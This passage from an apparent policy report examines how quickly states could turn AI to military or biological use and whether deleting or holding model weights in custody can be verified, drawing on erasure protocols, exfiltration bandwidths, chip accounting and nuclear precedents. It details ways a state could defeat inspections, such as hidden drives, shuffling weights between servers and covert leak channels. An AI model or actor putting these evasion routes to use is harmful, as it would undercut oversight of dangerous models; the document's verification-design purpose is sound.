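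Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several options and then used a wrong one. By their last attempt, 27 were using the wrong materials and four had the right materials but the wrong method. The other 29 were using an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 20% of all 60.

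So the hands-on work may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. But 41% is probably too high an estimate for beginners in general. People who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so giving the others a correct plan would not necessarily raise them to the same level.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. They think a new trial might find a larger benefit. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that newer models, though better at answering biology questions, struggled with a complete design task, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, from October 2026.

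Studies of beginners are a poor guide to the risk from states, which can employ specialists who recognise a bad answer and know what to ask next. Anthropic's trial suggests that AI helps such specialists considerably with planning, but no published trial seems to measure how much it helps experts at the laboratory bench. GovAI urges researchers to start testing ways to run such a trial. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had already used Claude for risky biology research, as Gounder (2026) recounts in *Anthropic report*.

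A state with a biological weapons programme is already dangerous without a new model, so U measures how soon the model makes that programme significantly more dangerous to others. Better planning could avoid some failed experiments, but the rest would still take as long as the organisms take to grow.

### Why armies take years to use a new technology

A model might design a better drone in an afternoon. Before using the drone in combat, an armed force has to buy it, test it, train people to use it and settle on a *doctrine*, its agreed way of fighting. Each step can delay the next. Funding may not be available until next year's budget. Testers have to find out whether the drone mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher, and whether it still works when the enemy jams its radio. Operators and mechanics need months of practice. Commanders have to decide who may approve an attack and what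 the infantry should do differently with drones overhead.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. A cheap rifle that soldiers use much like their old one can spread quickly. An aircraft carrier is expensive and changes how a navy fights. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan did not show what carrier fleets could do until the Second World War.

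Military uses of AI differ in how much money and organisational change they require. Software that summarises intelligence reports is cheap and fits into an existing office. Replacing tank regiments with swarms of drones would require new factories, new training and the consent of officers whose careers are in tanks. Horowitz's theory predicts that the software will spread quickly and the drone swarms slowly, even if the same AI model made both possible.

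Recent military programs roughly fit this pattern, with software moving faster than physical equipment. In April 2017 the US Defense Department set up Project Maven to have AI search drone video for people and vehicles, and troops were using a first version by the end of the year. NATO bought a much more developed system of the same name in March 2025, about six months after setting out its requirements. In August 2023 the Defense Department launched Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, mostly drones, within two years. It reportedly had hundreds by the deadline.

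War can make armed forces adopt new weapons faster. Within about two years of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, drones had become one of Ukraine's main weapons, and in 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for them. But Ukraine was adapting fairly simple machines, and its soldiers could report every day on what had failed in combat. A state preparing in peacetime has more time but gets much less of this feedback.

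Faster design alone saves little time. Suppose, for illustration, that a state needs one year to design a new weapon, two for prototypes and testing, and two for production and training. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the total falls from five years to 4.1. To get the weapon within a year, the state would also have to shorten the other stages.

The need for secrecy makes military use harder. A few dozen hackers can use a secret model, but an army that reorganises around it has to tell thousands of officers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Its exercises and new factories may also show up in satellite images. Other states could then learn of the prohibited training run long before the army was ready to use the model.

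### Would very capable AI remove the delays?

These military delays bear on a wider dispute about how fast AI will change the world. The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades.

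Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new method changes how people work only after developers turn it into a reliable product, individuals learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give the electrification of factories as a precedent, since owners had to reorganise their businesses before they gained much from electric power. A later guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology adds the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious cost. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

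The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040: Plan A*, disagrees. Its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, also from April 2025, describes AI that automates AI research and then quickly becomes far more capable. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to adopt specialised prediction software, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to arrange it. A general-purpose model is easy to adopt because people can consult it much as they would an assistant.

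The group also thinks that the only adopters who matter are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Once AI is much more capable than people, its owners could use it to get around the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. The group cites $800 million of contracts that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025 as evidence that armed forces are interested. In *AI 2027*, such contracts did not come until late 2026. But the group concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially those that require building robots or refitting factories.

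The example of the doctors is good evidence about individuals. An officer can ask a model to check a plan tomorrow, with or without permission. But an officer can't start using a new missile that way, and a contract for AI software doesn't mean an army fights differently. For weapons and reorganised forces, Narayanan and Kapoor probably have the stronger argument as long as AI remains roughly as capable as it is now.

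Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is much less reassuring about small groups. In May 2026, they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that attackers can do damage without waiting for a large organisation to change how it works. They instead base their views on misuse on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more. Laboratory work would limit a secret biological project run by a few dozen specialists, but the habits of a large institution would not.

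The two camps also agree on a good deal. In November 2025 they published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy such AI within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will have failed. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example because AI repeatedly improves itself. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether such AI is coming soon, and whether it could emerge from a laboratory without years of practice in the outside world.

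Adoption figures can't settle this, because one side can cite how fast AI has spread and the other how lightly most people use it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI had reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* put adoption at 62% in May 2026, but only a quarter of users used it every day. Test scores don't help much either, because the joint essay predicts that AI will match experts on most existing tests within a few years whichever side is right.

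A better test would track, over several generations of models, the delay between a model being able to do a job and an institution relying on it. The institution should have strict testing rules and physical equipment, as an air force does. Suppose one AI-designed aircraft takes five years to go from finished design to regular service. If the next takes two years because AI has also sped up the testing, paperwork and manufacturing, the AI Futures Project's view gains a lot of support. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what sets the pace if designs arrive in days but still take five years to enter service. So far there are too few such cases to measure. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected human and organisational change to set the pace (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*).

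### How long the physical uses take

The estimates below, like those for hacking and codebreaking, cover the time after a working model exists. They are judgments based on the trials and cases above and assume models about as capable as those of late 2026. If much more capable AI removed the delays, the military estimates would fall the most.

A state could also start the physical work early, as it could with the non-nuclear parts of a bomb, by equipping laboratories and building drone factories while the model is still in training. This would shorten every estimate in the table, but the state would have to spend the money before knowing what the model would recommend, and a factory is harder to hide than software. Governments that want a cautious figure should use the low end of each range and assume that a state with an old weapons programme has already done much of the work.

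| Use | U | Main evidence | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons: improving an existing state programme | Months to a few years | Soviet experience; Anthropic's trial of written plans | Low, because no published trial tests experts at the bench |
| Biological weapons: state with good laboratories but no programme | One to several years | Soviet experience of moving production | Low |
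| Biological weapons: beginners without expert help | Many months, or never | Active Site's trial; Aum Shinrikyo | Moderate for models of mid-2025, low for newer ones |
| Military planning and intelligence analysis | Weeks to months | Project Maven's first version | Moderate for first use, low for any decisive advantage |
| Large numbers of new drones or similar weapons | One to three years | Replicator; Ukraine | Low to moderate |
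| A new type of major weapon, or a force reorganised around AI | Five years or more | Aircraft carriers and Horowitz's theory | Moderate for current AI, low for much more capable AI |

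## Can a state prove that it has deleted trained weights?

A state could probably prove that a particular computer no longer holds a model's weights. It has no way to prove that nobody kept a copy somewhere else. People who talk about "deleting" a model may mean any of three claims, which need very different evidence:

| Claim | What could support it | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This device no longer holds the weights | A test that fills the device's memory with other data | Hidden or altered hardware |
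| No device holds the weights | Monitoring that began before the weights existed | One unmonitored hour is enough to make copies |
| Nobody can rebuild the capability | No known method | Surviving code, data, skills and related models |

Even an honest government may not know whether every copy of the weights is gone. If an employee or a foreign spy took one, the government could wipe all its own machines and still make a false declaration without realising it.

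### How a device can show that it is empty

A device with a fixed amount of memory can't hold a full load of random data and also keep something else. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, turned this into a test in 2010. They wanted to clear malicious software from cheap devices such as wireless sensors. In its simplest form, the test has four steps:

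1. The inspector's computer generates as many random bits as the device can store.
2. The device writes them over everything in its memory.
3. The device sends them all back.
4. The inspector's computer checks that they match.

The data must be random because a device could compress patterned data and use the freed space to store weights. If a 70 GB model is hidden on a server with 100 GB of memory, the server has room for only 30 GB of the random data and can't reproduce the rest.

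Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device reply with a short code calculated from all the data and a secret key. The key is the last piece of random data to arrive, because a device that had it earlier could calculate the code as the data came in and discard the data. The inspector can also check a random sample of blocks. If a device has failed to store 1% of its blocks, checking 512 of them will catch it more than 99% of the time.

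The test depends on the inspector knowing how much memory the device has. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has altered the hardware, and note that software checks can't work in general if somebody has. That assumption is reasonable when the threat is malicious software on a sensor, because software can't solder on an extra memory chip, but a state can add memory to its own machines.

The device must also get no outside help, since it could send the random data to another device and fetch them back when asked. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, found that every software method up to 2019 assumed an isolated device. Bursuc and colleagues' *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) relaxes this assumption by timing the replies, because fetching data from elsewhere takes longer, but the guarantee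 is weaker. In Gil-Pons and colleagues' example of a device with 8 kilobytes of memory, 71 rounds of timing guarantee erasure of only 90% of the memory, with a 1-in-1,000 chance that cheating succeeds.

Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven methods on three small devices, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. A trillion-weight model takes up more than two million times that much space. The researchers also distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent destruction, which has to withstand a laboratory's attempts to recover the old data. Inspectors worried about recovery could insist on shredding the drives.

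### Wiping AI servers

*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes how the engineering firm Amodo Design tried the method on AI hardware. Filling a rack of servers with 500 terabytes of random data sent over a 400-gigabit link would take nearly three hours, so Amodo had the servers generate the data themselves from a short starting value.

This creates a new way to cheat, because a server that generated the data could discard them and generate them again when asked. To prevent this, the software calculates each number from several earlier ones, so recreating a single number requires a long series of calculations. The inspector demands an answer within a millisecond. The processor Amodo tested could do about 40,900 of the calculations in that time, but recreating a number takes at least 65,536, so a server that answers in time must have stored the number.

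At first, filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 GB) would have taken 61 hours, because the software had to calculate about 2,000 numbers for every one it kept. Dividing the memory into small, independent pieces made this much faster. Scaling up from tests on H200 chips, Amodo now estimates that filling the memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

Disks take much longer than memory. Amodo's test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, which took more than an hour and a half. The 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take over 24 hours. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, similarly estimates tens of minutes for the memory of a whole group of racks and hours for its disks.

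A wipe that takes a day would be fast enough for a state that wanted to cooperate. Other problems are harder:

- **Leftover memory.** The wiping program and the operating system need some space for themselves. Amodo expects to get this below one gibibyte per system. A thousand systems with that much left over would have room for a trillion-weight model.
- **Timing.** The owner could move the weights from one server to the next as the inspectors worked through the building, so all the servers need wiping at once. The one-millisecond limit doesn't prevent this, because a reply from a neighbouring server takes only a few microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a test over the network can tell one server's memory from another's. Inspectors could unplug the cables instead.
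- **Other equipment.** Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.
- **Hidden drives.** MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) warns that an owner might keep data on drives it hadn't declared, and suggests opening some servers to look for them.

Random inspections are good at finding widespread cheating. If 1% of a very large number of servers contain a hidden drive, inspectors who open 100 at random have a 63% chance of finding at least one drive, and inspectors who open 300 have a 95% chance. But a state needs only one drive to keep a model. If that drive is in one of 1,000 servers, inspectors who open 100 have a 10% chance of finding it, and they have no chance if the state keeps it in a building they don't inspect.

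### Why quantum deletion does not help

A technique from quantum cryptography called *certified deletion* lets the recipient of an encrypted message prove that they have given it up. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described it in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020). The sender stores some of the information needed to read the message in quantum particles, such as photons. Nobody can copy a particle's unknown quantum state, and the wrong kind of measurement destroys the information in it. To delete the message, the recipient makes a measurement of this kind and sends back the results, which the sender can check. After that, the recipient can't read the message even with the decryption key.

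The guarantee covers only a recipient who has not yet decrypted the message, because decryption produces an ordinary file that the recipient can copy freely. A model's weights are an ordinary file from the first day of training, and chips have to read them as ordinary numbers to run the model. Keeping the weights in quantum form throughout would require training and running the model on a quantum computer far larger than any that exists.

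### How quickly a copy can leave

Inspectors could instead try to stop copies from leaving the building where the model was trained. A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, is a file of 560 billion bits. MIRI calculates that it would take more than three years to get out through a hidden channel that carries 5,000 bits a second. The same arithmetic gives very different answers for faster routes:

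| Route | Bits per second | 70 billion weights | A trillion weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's example of a hidden channel | 5 thousand | 3.5 years | 51 years |
| Radio signals from memory chips, through a concrete wall | 100 thousand | 65 days | 2.5 years |
| Sound through a thick steel plate | 17 million | 9 hours | 5 days |
| Fast internet connection | 1 billion | 9 minutes | 2 hours |
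| Data-centre link | 400 billion | 1.4 seconds | 20 seconds |

The speeds for radio and sound come from laboratory experiments that MIRI cites. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve all the times.

MIRI thinks a guarded data centre could limit hidden leaks to a few thousand bits per second by combining metal enclosures, jamming, sensors and unannounced inspections. The parts would cost less than 1% as much as the computers they protect. This estimate comes from three weeks of research, mostly reading, so it needs testing against people trying to extract data. The scheme also depends on searching everyone who enters or leaves, since a visitor could carry the whole model out on a portable drive.

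Inspectors would still have to watch the ordinary cables, which carry far more data than any hidden channel. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Inspectors could later ask to see some of the data and check it against the hashes. The method covers only computers the inspectors know about and does not address how to find undeclared ones.

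All of this works only if monitoring begins before the training run does, because training software saves copies of the weights along the way. In one unmonitored hour, somebody with a data-centre link could send out 180 copies of a trillion-weight model. If monitoring began in time, inspectors could say that the weights had appeared inside a closed building and that nothing large enough to contain them had left. That would also be the natural starting point for any joint custody. If a state trained a model in secret, no later inspection can make up for the missing monitoring.

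An agreement could at least prepare for models that states train openly. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control. Baker also recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly if governments later want to. Starting early is especially valuable for verifying deletion because records of where the weights went can't be created afterwards.

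### What inspectors could check in South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and took them apart before any inspector saw them. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee in charge of the work, dates the start of dismantling to July 1990. It was nearly finished when the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and the first inspection team arrived that November. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, South Africa didn't mention a weapons programme in the list of nuclear material it gave the IAEA, and President de Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993.

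By the time inspectors arrived, South Africa had melted the uranium from its bombs into ingots and put it in a safe, one inspector recalled in a discussion published by PNNL, an American national laboratory. The inspectors had no bombs left to count, but they could check whether all the uranium was there, because dismantling a bomb doesn't destroy its uranium.

Uranium bookkeeping can start at the enrichment plant as well as at the store. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has taken in natural uranium containing 700 kg of uranium-235, and its waste contains 400 kg. The other 300 kg must be in its products. If the state can show inspectors only 275 kg, it has to account for the missing 25 kg, which is enough for a bomb.

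The IAEA reported in 1992 that the inspectors in South Africa had calculated balances of this kind and audited the plants' records. They found no evidence that the declared stock was incomplete, but the figures for both enrichment plants showed "apparent discrepancies". The following year the IAEA reported that members of the team had made four more visits, partly to look into the discrepancies.

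South Africa's enriched uranium was difficult to account for because the plant that made the weapons material had run for more than a decade, with a long stoppage after an accident in 1979, and had also made fuel for a research reactor and a power station. Cochran (1994), in *Highly enriched uranium production for South African nuclear weapons*, estimated that the country had produced the equivalent of 735 kg of 90% enriched uranium, give or take 53 kg. That margin alone is about two significant quantities. The total could have supplied 12 bombs like the one used on Hiroshima, though the surplus was apparently less enriched. The IAEA eventually accepted that the figures were consistent, allowing for normal uncertainty.

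South Africa also said it had destroyed the drawings and computer software for its bombs, according to *South Africa* (2023), an archive's summary of a report on the inspections. Inspectors could not use the uranium accounts to check this claim, because weighing uranium would not reveal whether an engineer had kept a photocopy of a drawing. Model weights are like the drawings in this respect, except that someone with the weights has the finished product, not just the instructions for making it.

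South Africa's openness mattered too. De Klerk gave inspectors full access to the former weapons sites and their records, and Stumpf contrasts this with the confrontations over inspections in Iraq and North Korea. A government that had deleted a model could offer similar access and let its engineers speak freely. That might persuade other states, especially if the government had clearly changed its policy. But a government that had secretly kept a copy on one drive could offer the same access, as long as few people knew about it.

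### Could records of chip use replace the uranium accounts?

Baker and colleagues propose accounting for AI computing in a similar way, by checking that all large-scale use of chips went to permitted work. They prefer to track chips because data and algorithms take up little physical space, and electricity and water have too many other uses.

Inspectors could use records like these to check whether a state had enough unexplained computing to train another model. For example, a state with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours available a year. If inspectors can account for all but 6%, the margin that Dean and Larsen hope for, 53 million chip-hours remain unexplained. The 90-day run on 29,000 chips in the earlier example needs 63 million, so the state could not have secretly repeated it that year. But it could have repeated DeepSeek-V3's pretraining nearly 20 times. Over two years, the unexplained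 chip-hours would be enough for the 90-day run as well.

Chip records could therefore put an upper bound on the number of large models that a state might have trained in secret, much as uranium accounts do for bombs, but not on the number of copies of each model. If a state admits to training one model and wipes it from 1,000 servers, the records will match its declaration even if somebody has kept a copy at home.

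The records would be more useful for checking whether anyone is running the model. Inspectors who can account for a state's chips can rule out heavy use of a supposedly deleted model on those chips, but not its use on two hidden servers.

### What survives deletion

Even if a state has erased every copy of the finished weights, it may still have several things that help it regain the capability or make up for the loss.

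*Earlier versions.* A state that kept a *checkpoint* (a copy saved during training) from two-thirds of the way through a 90-day run would have 30 days of pretraining to repeat. Cankaya gives the example of a rule requiring developers to register a hash of every checkpoint with an independent body, without revealing the weights. Inspectors would then know how many versions should exist. But hashes are poor at finding hidden copies, because a tiny change to one weight gives the file a completely different hash and leaves the model just as useful.

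The training code and data are also ordinary files, as easy to hide as the weights. A state that kept both could repeat the run on the same chips in about 90 days, the time the original run took.

Engineers remember which methods worked, and other states can't realistically expect them to forget. A team rebuilding a model could therefore skip much of the original research and many of the trial runs.

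Training one model on another's answers is called *distillation*. DeepSeek used it to pass some of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. Deleting R1 would have left both the smaller models and the examples intact.

Training examples can also be much easier to smuggle out than weights. If each of the 800,000 examples took up 20 kilobytes, the set would come to 16 GB, or perhaps 4 GB when compressed. The compressed set would take about two and a half months to leave through MIRI's 5,000-bit-per-second channel, compared with 51 years for a trillion weights. A limit on leaks that protects the weights very well might therefore do little to prevent distillation. If the model had paying customers, its answers would already have been sent outside the facility in normal use.

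Deleting a model's weights does not erase the results of its earlier use. A state can keep a list of previously unknown flaws the model found in a rival's software, which fits in a short document, and hackers the model helped break into a ministry stay in the network after the model is gone.

A state might offer to remove only the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest of the model, a process called *unlearning*. Scher and Thiergart judge current techniques insufficient and think better ones might take one to five years to develop. They say the problem may be unsolvable for advanced models, in which dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap. Even perfect unlearning would not prove that the state had kept no copy of the original model.

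Rebuilding also gets easier as chips and algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computation needed, the state in the example could rebuild its model in 45 days, or in 90 days with half the chips.

Deletion can still be worth demanding because it can delay a state, just as destroying an enrichment plant delays a state whose engineers know how to build another. If no copy or close substitute survives, the state needs a new training run, and a large one takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. If inspectors are watching those chips by then, they may detect the run before it finishes. Some proposals go further and would destroy existing models. It would be even harder to verify that no copies remain in that case, because many people already have copies of open-weight models.

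## Can weights be held in escrow or under international custody?

International custody can limit how a state uses a model only if outsiders have watched the weights since training began. Otherwise the state can hand over one copy and keep another, which is also why it cannot prove that it has deleted a model. Custody is therefore mainly an option for models that states train openly.

The simplest arrangements are forms of *escrow*, in which a third party holds something and releases it only on agreed terms. The table starts with the weakest arrangement.

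| Arrangement | What it proves | What it prevents | What the owner can do with a hidden second copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depositing a fingerprint | That a file shown later is the one registered | Swapping in a different model for an inspection | Anything, since a fingerprint restricts nothing |
| Depositing an encrypted copy | That the file existed by a certain date, once someone unlocks it | Loss or alteration of the evidence | Anything |
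| Splitting the key to that copy | That enough key holders agreed to unlock it | One party unlocking it alone | Anything, without asking the key holders |
| Running the model only in a jointly watched data centre | Which model ran there, and for what | Unapproved use of the copy inside | Run it on other chips |

### Fingerprints and snapshots

The fingerprint is a hash of the file. Suppose a company registers a new model's hash in January, and inspectors want to test the model's hacking ability in June. If the company offers them a weaker model, the hash will not match. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this a *commitment* because it ties the owner to particular data without revealing them. However, the owner decides which models to register.

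Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system in which the chips themselves would record the weights:

1. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, each chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it that the owner can't alter.
2. The owner keeps a full record of the training run, including the data, the settings and regular checkpoints, and gives the inspectors hashes of this record.
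3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The owner loads the real files into a computer cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks them against the hashes and repeats short stretches of the training to see whether they produce the recorded weights.

Inspectors would need to check only a small fraction of chips. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly larger than the 90-day run in the earlier example, would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, each random check has about a 4% chance of finding a record of the run, so 60 checks over the year give a 90% chance of finding at least one. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could catch runs as small as 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide.

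The system is a design, and parts of it are unsolved. Nobody has a proven method for detecting a forged training record. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and some would have to be exempt because they do other work, such as climate modelling. The system also covers only training, and Shavit does not try to prevent the weights from being copied afterwards.

Cankaya doubts that rival states could trust each other's chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and the change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya would instead record hashes of network traffic, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*,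 and have each side check the results on its own machines. This too is a working draft.

### Encrypted copies and split keys

An owner could also encrypt the weights and deposit the file with an international agency. Without the key, the agency can't run the model or tell the file from random noise, so the deposit proves little until someone decrypts it. But if other states later suspected that the model had carried out an attack, inspectors could decrypt the deposited copy and test it for evidence. A deposit might also make states more willing to delete their own copies, because they could get the model back if the agreement collapsed.

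The parties would then have to decide who keeps the key. *Secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, lets them divide the key among several holders so that none can use it alone. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The person dividing the key picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and works out 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*² for each holder, where *x* is the holder's number. Each holder's share is the remainder after dividing the result by 17.

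| Holder (*x*) | 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*² | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 33 | 16 |
| 3 | 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 99 | 14 |
| 5 | 147 | 11 |

Three points determine a curve of this type, and the key is the curve's value at *x* = 0. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can calculate it as 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7. Any other three holders get the same answer with different multipliers. If only holders 1 and 2 cooperate, they know that the key is the third share minus 3. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and so could the key, so they have learned nothing about the key. Real keys have about 78 digits, which makes them infeasible to guess.

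How many key holders must agree to unlock the weights is a political choice. Harack and colleagues discuss split keys for licences that allow AI chips to run, and the same trade-off applies to weights. If a key is split among five holders and all must agree, each has a veto, and destroying one share locks the model permanently. If three are enough, the model survives the loss of two shares, but three holders can unlock it against the owner's wishes. Requiring a second key that only the owner holds would prevent this, but it would also give the owner a veto.

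Organisations already use such methods for important keys. The master key that protects the internet's domain name system is kept in guarded safes, and at least three of a site's seven appointed officers must attend before anyone can use it. That key has been in special hardware since it was created, whereas a model's owner had readable weights before encrypting them. The computer that decrypts the model will also hold a readable copy.

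A hidden copy of the weights would be useless if they had never existed in readable form outside the chips used to train the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this *model locking*. The chips encrypt the weights during training, and a third party holds the key needed to run the model anywhere else. The developer can still train and test the model on those chips, so model locking does not prevent misuse inside the company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a related device, a tamper-resistant "secure weight module", but does not present it as a complete solution.

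Escrow and international custody both depend on hardware that rivals would have to trust. Harack and colleagues expect that chips with new security features would take several years to make up a meaningful part of the world's AI computing. A state that trained a model in secret would presumably use chips without those features.

### A data centre that both sides watch

Harack and colleagues also describe a *neutral, mutually verified data centre*. Rival states would build it together, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either, and both would monitor its hardware, staff and security. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each side could have the right to wipe or destroy every device in it that stores data, because either might fear an attack on the building.

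The centre would mainly check models without revealing secrets. One state would bring its model and the other its tests, and both would see only the results. If the automatic tests were inconclusive, human assessors could look at the files and report only yes or no. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept limits on where they worked afterwards.

Harack and colleagues suggest that such centres could also train and run models. This would be true custody if the weights never left. To use the model freely, a state would have to smuggle the weights out or seize the building, and other states would notice a seizure. They could then cut the power and destroy the encryption key to the stored copy, which takes seconds, whereas wiping the disks could take a day. If they were too slow, the seizing state would have a finished model and the chips to run it, so U could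 be close to zero.

The choice of host matters for the same reason. Harack and colleagues think that a centre used only for checking would give its host little power. A centre that held the world's strongest model would be a much more tempting target.

No such centre seems to exist yet. Harack and colleagues think construction could start now, but they know of no robust, publicly available solution to the security problems. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the closest thing to a prototype, a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK's AI Security Institute supplied biology questions that it wanted to keep secret. OpenMined, a non-profit, put both into a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that the computer's operator can't normally read. Each party could approve or refuse every computation, and the test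 took under two hours once everything was in place.

The trial showed that two organisations can share control of a model. But the two were on good terms, and the set-up still had to be scaled up before it could handle the largest models. A state with physical access to the hardware might also be able to break into an enclave, so a joint centre would need constant guarding.

### What states have accepted for nuclear material

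In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. It also objected to foreign control of its industry and to a rule that would stop any state from vetoing punishment for violations. A UN commission endorsed the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

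A custody plan for AI would run into the same dispute over who goes first. The country with the strongest model would want to keep it until the custody system was working, and its rivals would be reluctant to submit to inspections while that country still had the model.

The IAEA's statute, which took effect in 1957, provides for a more modest form of custody. Article XII lets the agency require states under its safeguards to deposit plutonium and similar material beyond what they need for peaceful use. India and other countries objected during the negotiations because they feared too much outside control over their nuclear power programmes. The final text allows a state to keep what it needs and to reclaim the rest promptly for peaceful purposes.

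The agency has never applied this clause. Between 1978 and 1982 a group of experts tried to design an international plutonium store, but they could not agree on the conditions for returning material. Some governments wanted it returned on request, while others wanted the agency to examine its intended use first. Key holders for a deposited model would face much the same argument. In 1997 nine countries settled for publishing yearly figures on their civilian plutonium and kept the material themselves.

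Since 2019 the IAEA has owned a fuel bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, stored at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. That is roughly enough to fill one large power reactor. A country can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for political reasons and it meets the agency's conditions. Donors paid the $150 million cost. Some developing countries worried that the bank would become an excuse to stop them enriching their own uranium, so the IAEA's board made clear that no country had to give up its right to enrich. No country appears to have used the bank.

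States have also handed over nuclear material they already had. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, which lengthened its breakout time. Sending a copy of a model abroad would not delay its owner, who would still have the original.

The fuel bank was politically easier than the Baruch Plan because it required countries to give up so little. Governments might similarly accept a joint centre for testing models well before they agreed to keep their best models there.

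### Keeping the weights from thieves

A stolen copy undermines custody as much as one the owner has hidden. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. One tool, a USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device, costs $180. The study defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, Level 4 the routine operations of leading states, and Level 5 those states' top-priority operations.

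*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for Level 5. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in enclaves with no outside connection, and physical limits on outgoing data would hold even if other defences failed. The group wants leading companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Current chips don't meet the requirements, partly because their makers don't design them to resist physical attack. Private companies may also be unable to vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help.

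Developers say much less about what they have already achieved:

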